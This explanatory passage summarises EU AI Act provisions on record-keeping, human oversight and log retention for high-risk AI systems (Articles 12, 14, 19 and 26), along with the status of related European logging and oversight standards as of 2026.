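The European Commission's *Article 12*, on record-keeping, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. For most systems, the article does not list which fields to record, so it does not explicitly require logs of retrieved facts, reasoning or rejected alternatives.

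The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must record the reference database the system checked, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. This is the closest the article comes to requiring a record of the knowledge graph an agent used, but it does not expressly require a copy of the database as it stood at the time.

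The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires "appropriate human-machine interface tools" that let people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to interpret and override the system's output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, or overreliance on the system. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, which fits the idea of showing more detail for riskier actions. But the article sets no error-detection rate and no test for an interface. It also focuses on systems in use, so it gives little guidance on how someone should reconstruct a decision months later.

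According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must normally keep the logs under its control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. A bank must keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* reproduces a similar six-month rule for companies that provide the systems.

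Technical standards could add detail. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European logging standard published in May, has headings for choosing events, storage, protection and documentation, but none for displaying the logs. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), a notice from Serbia's standards institute, lists a separate draft on transparency and human oversight, which would be a more natural place for interface rules. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards requested for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.
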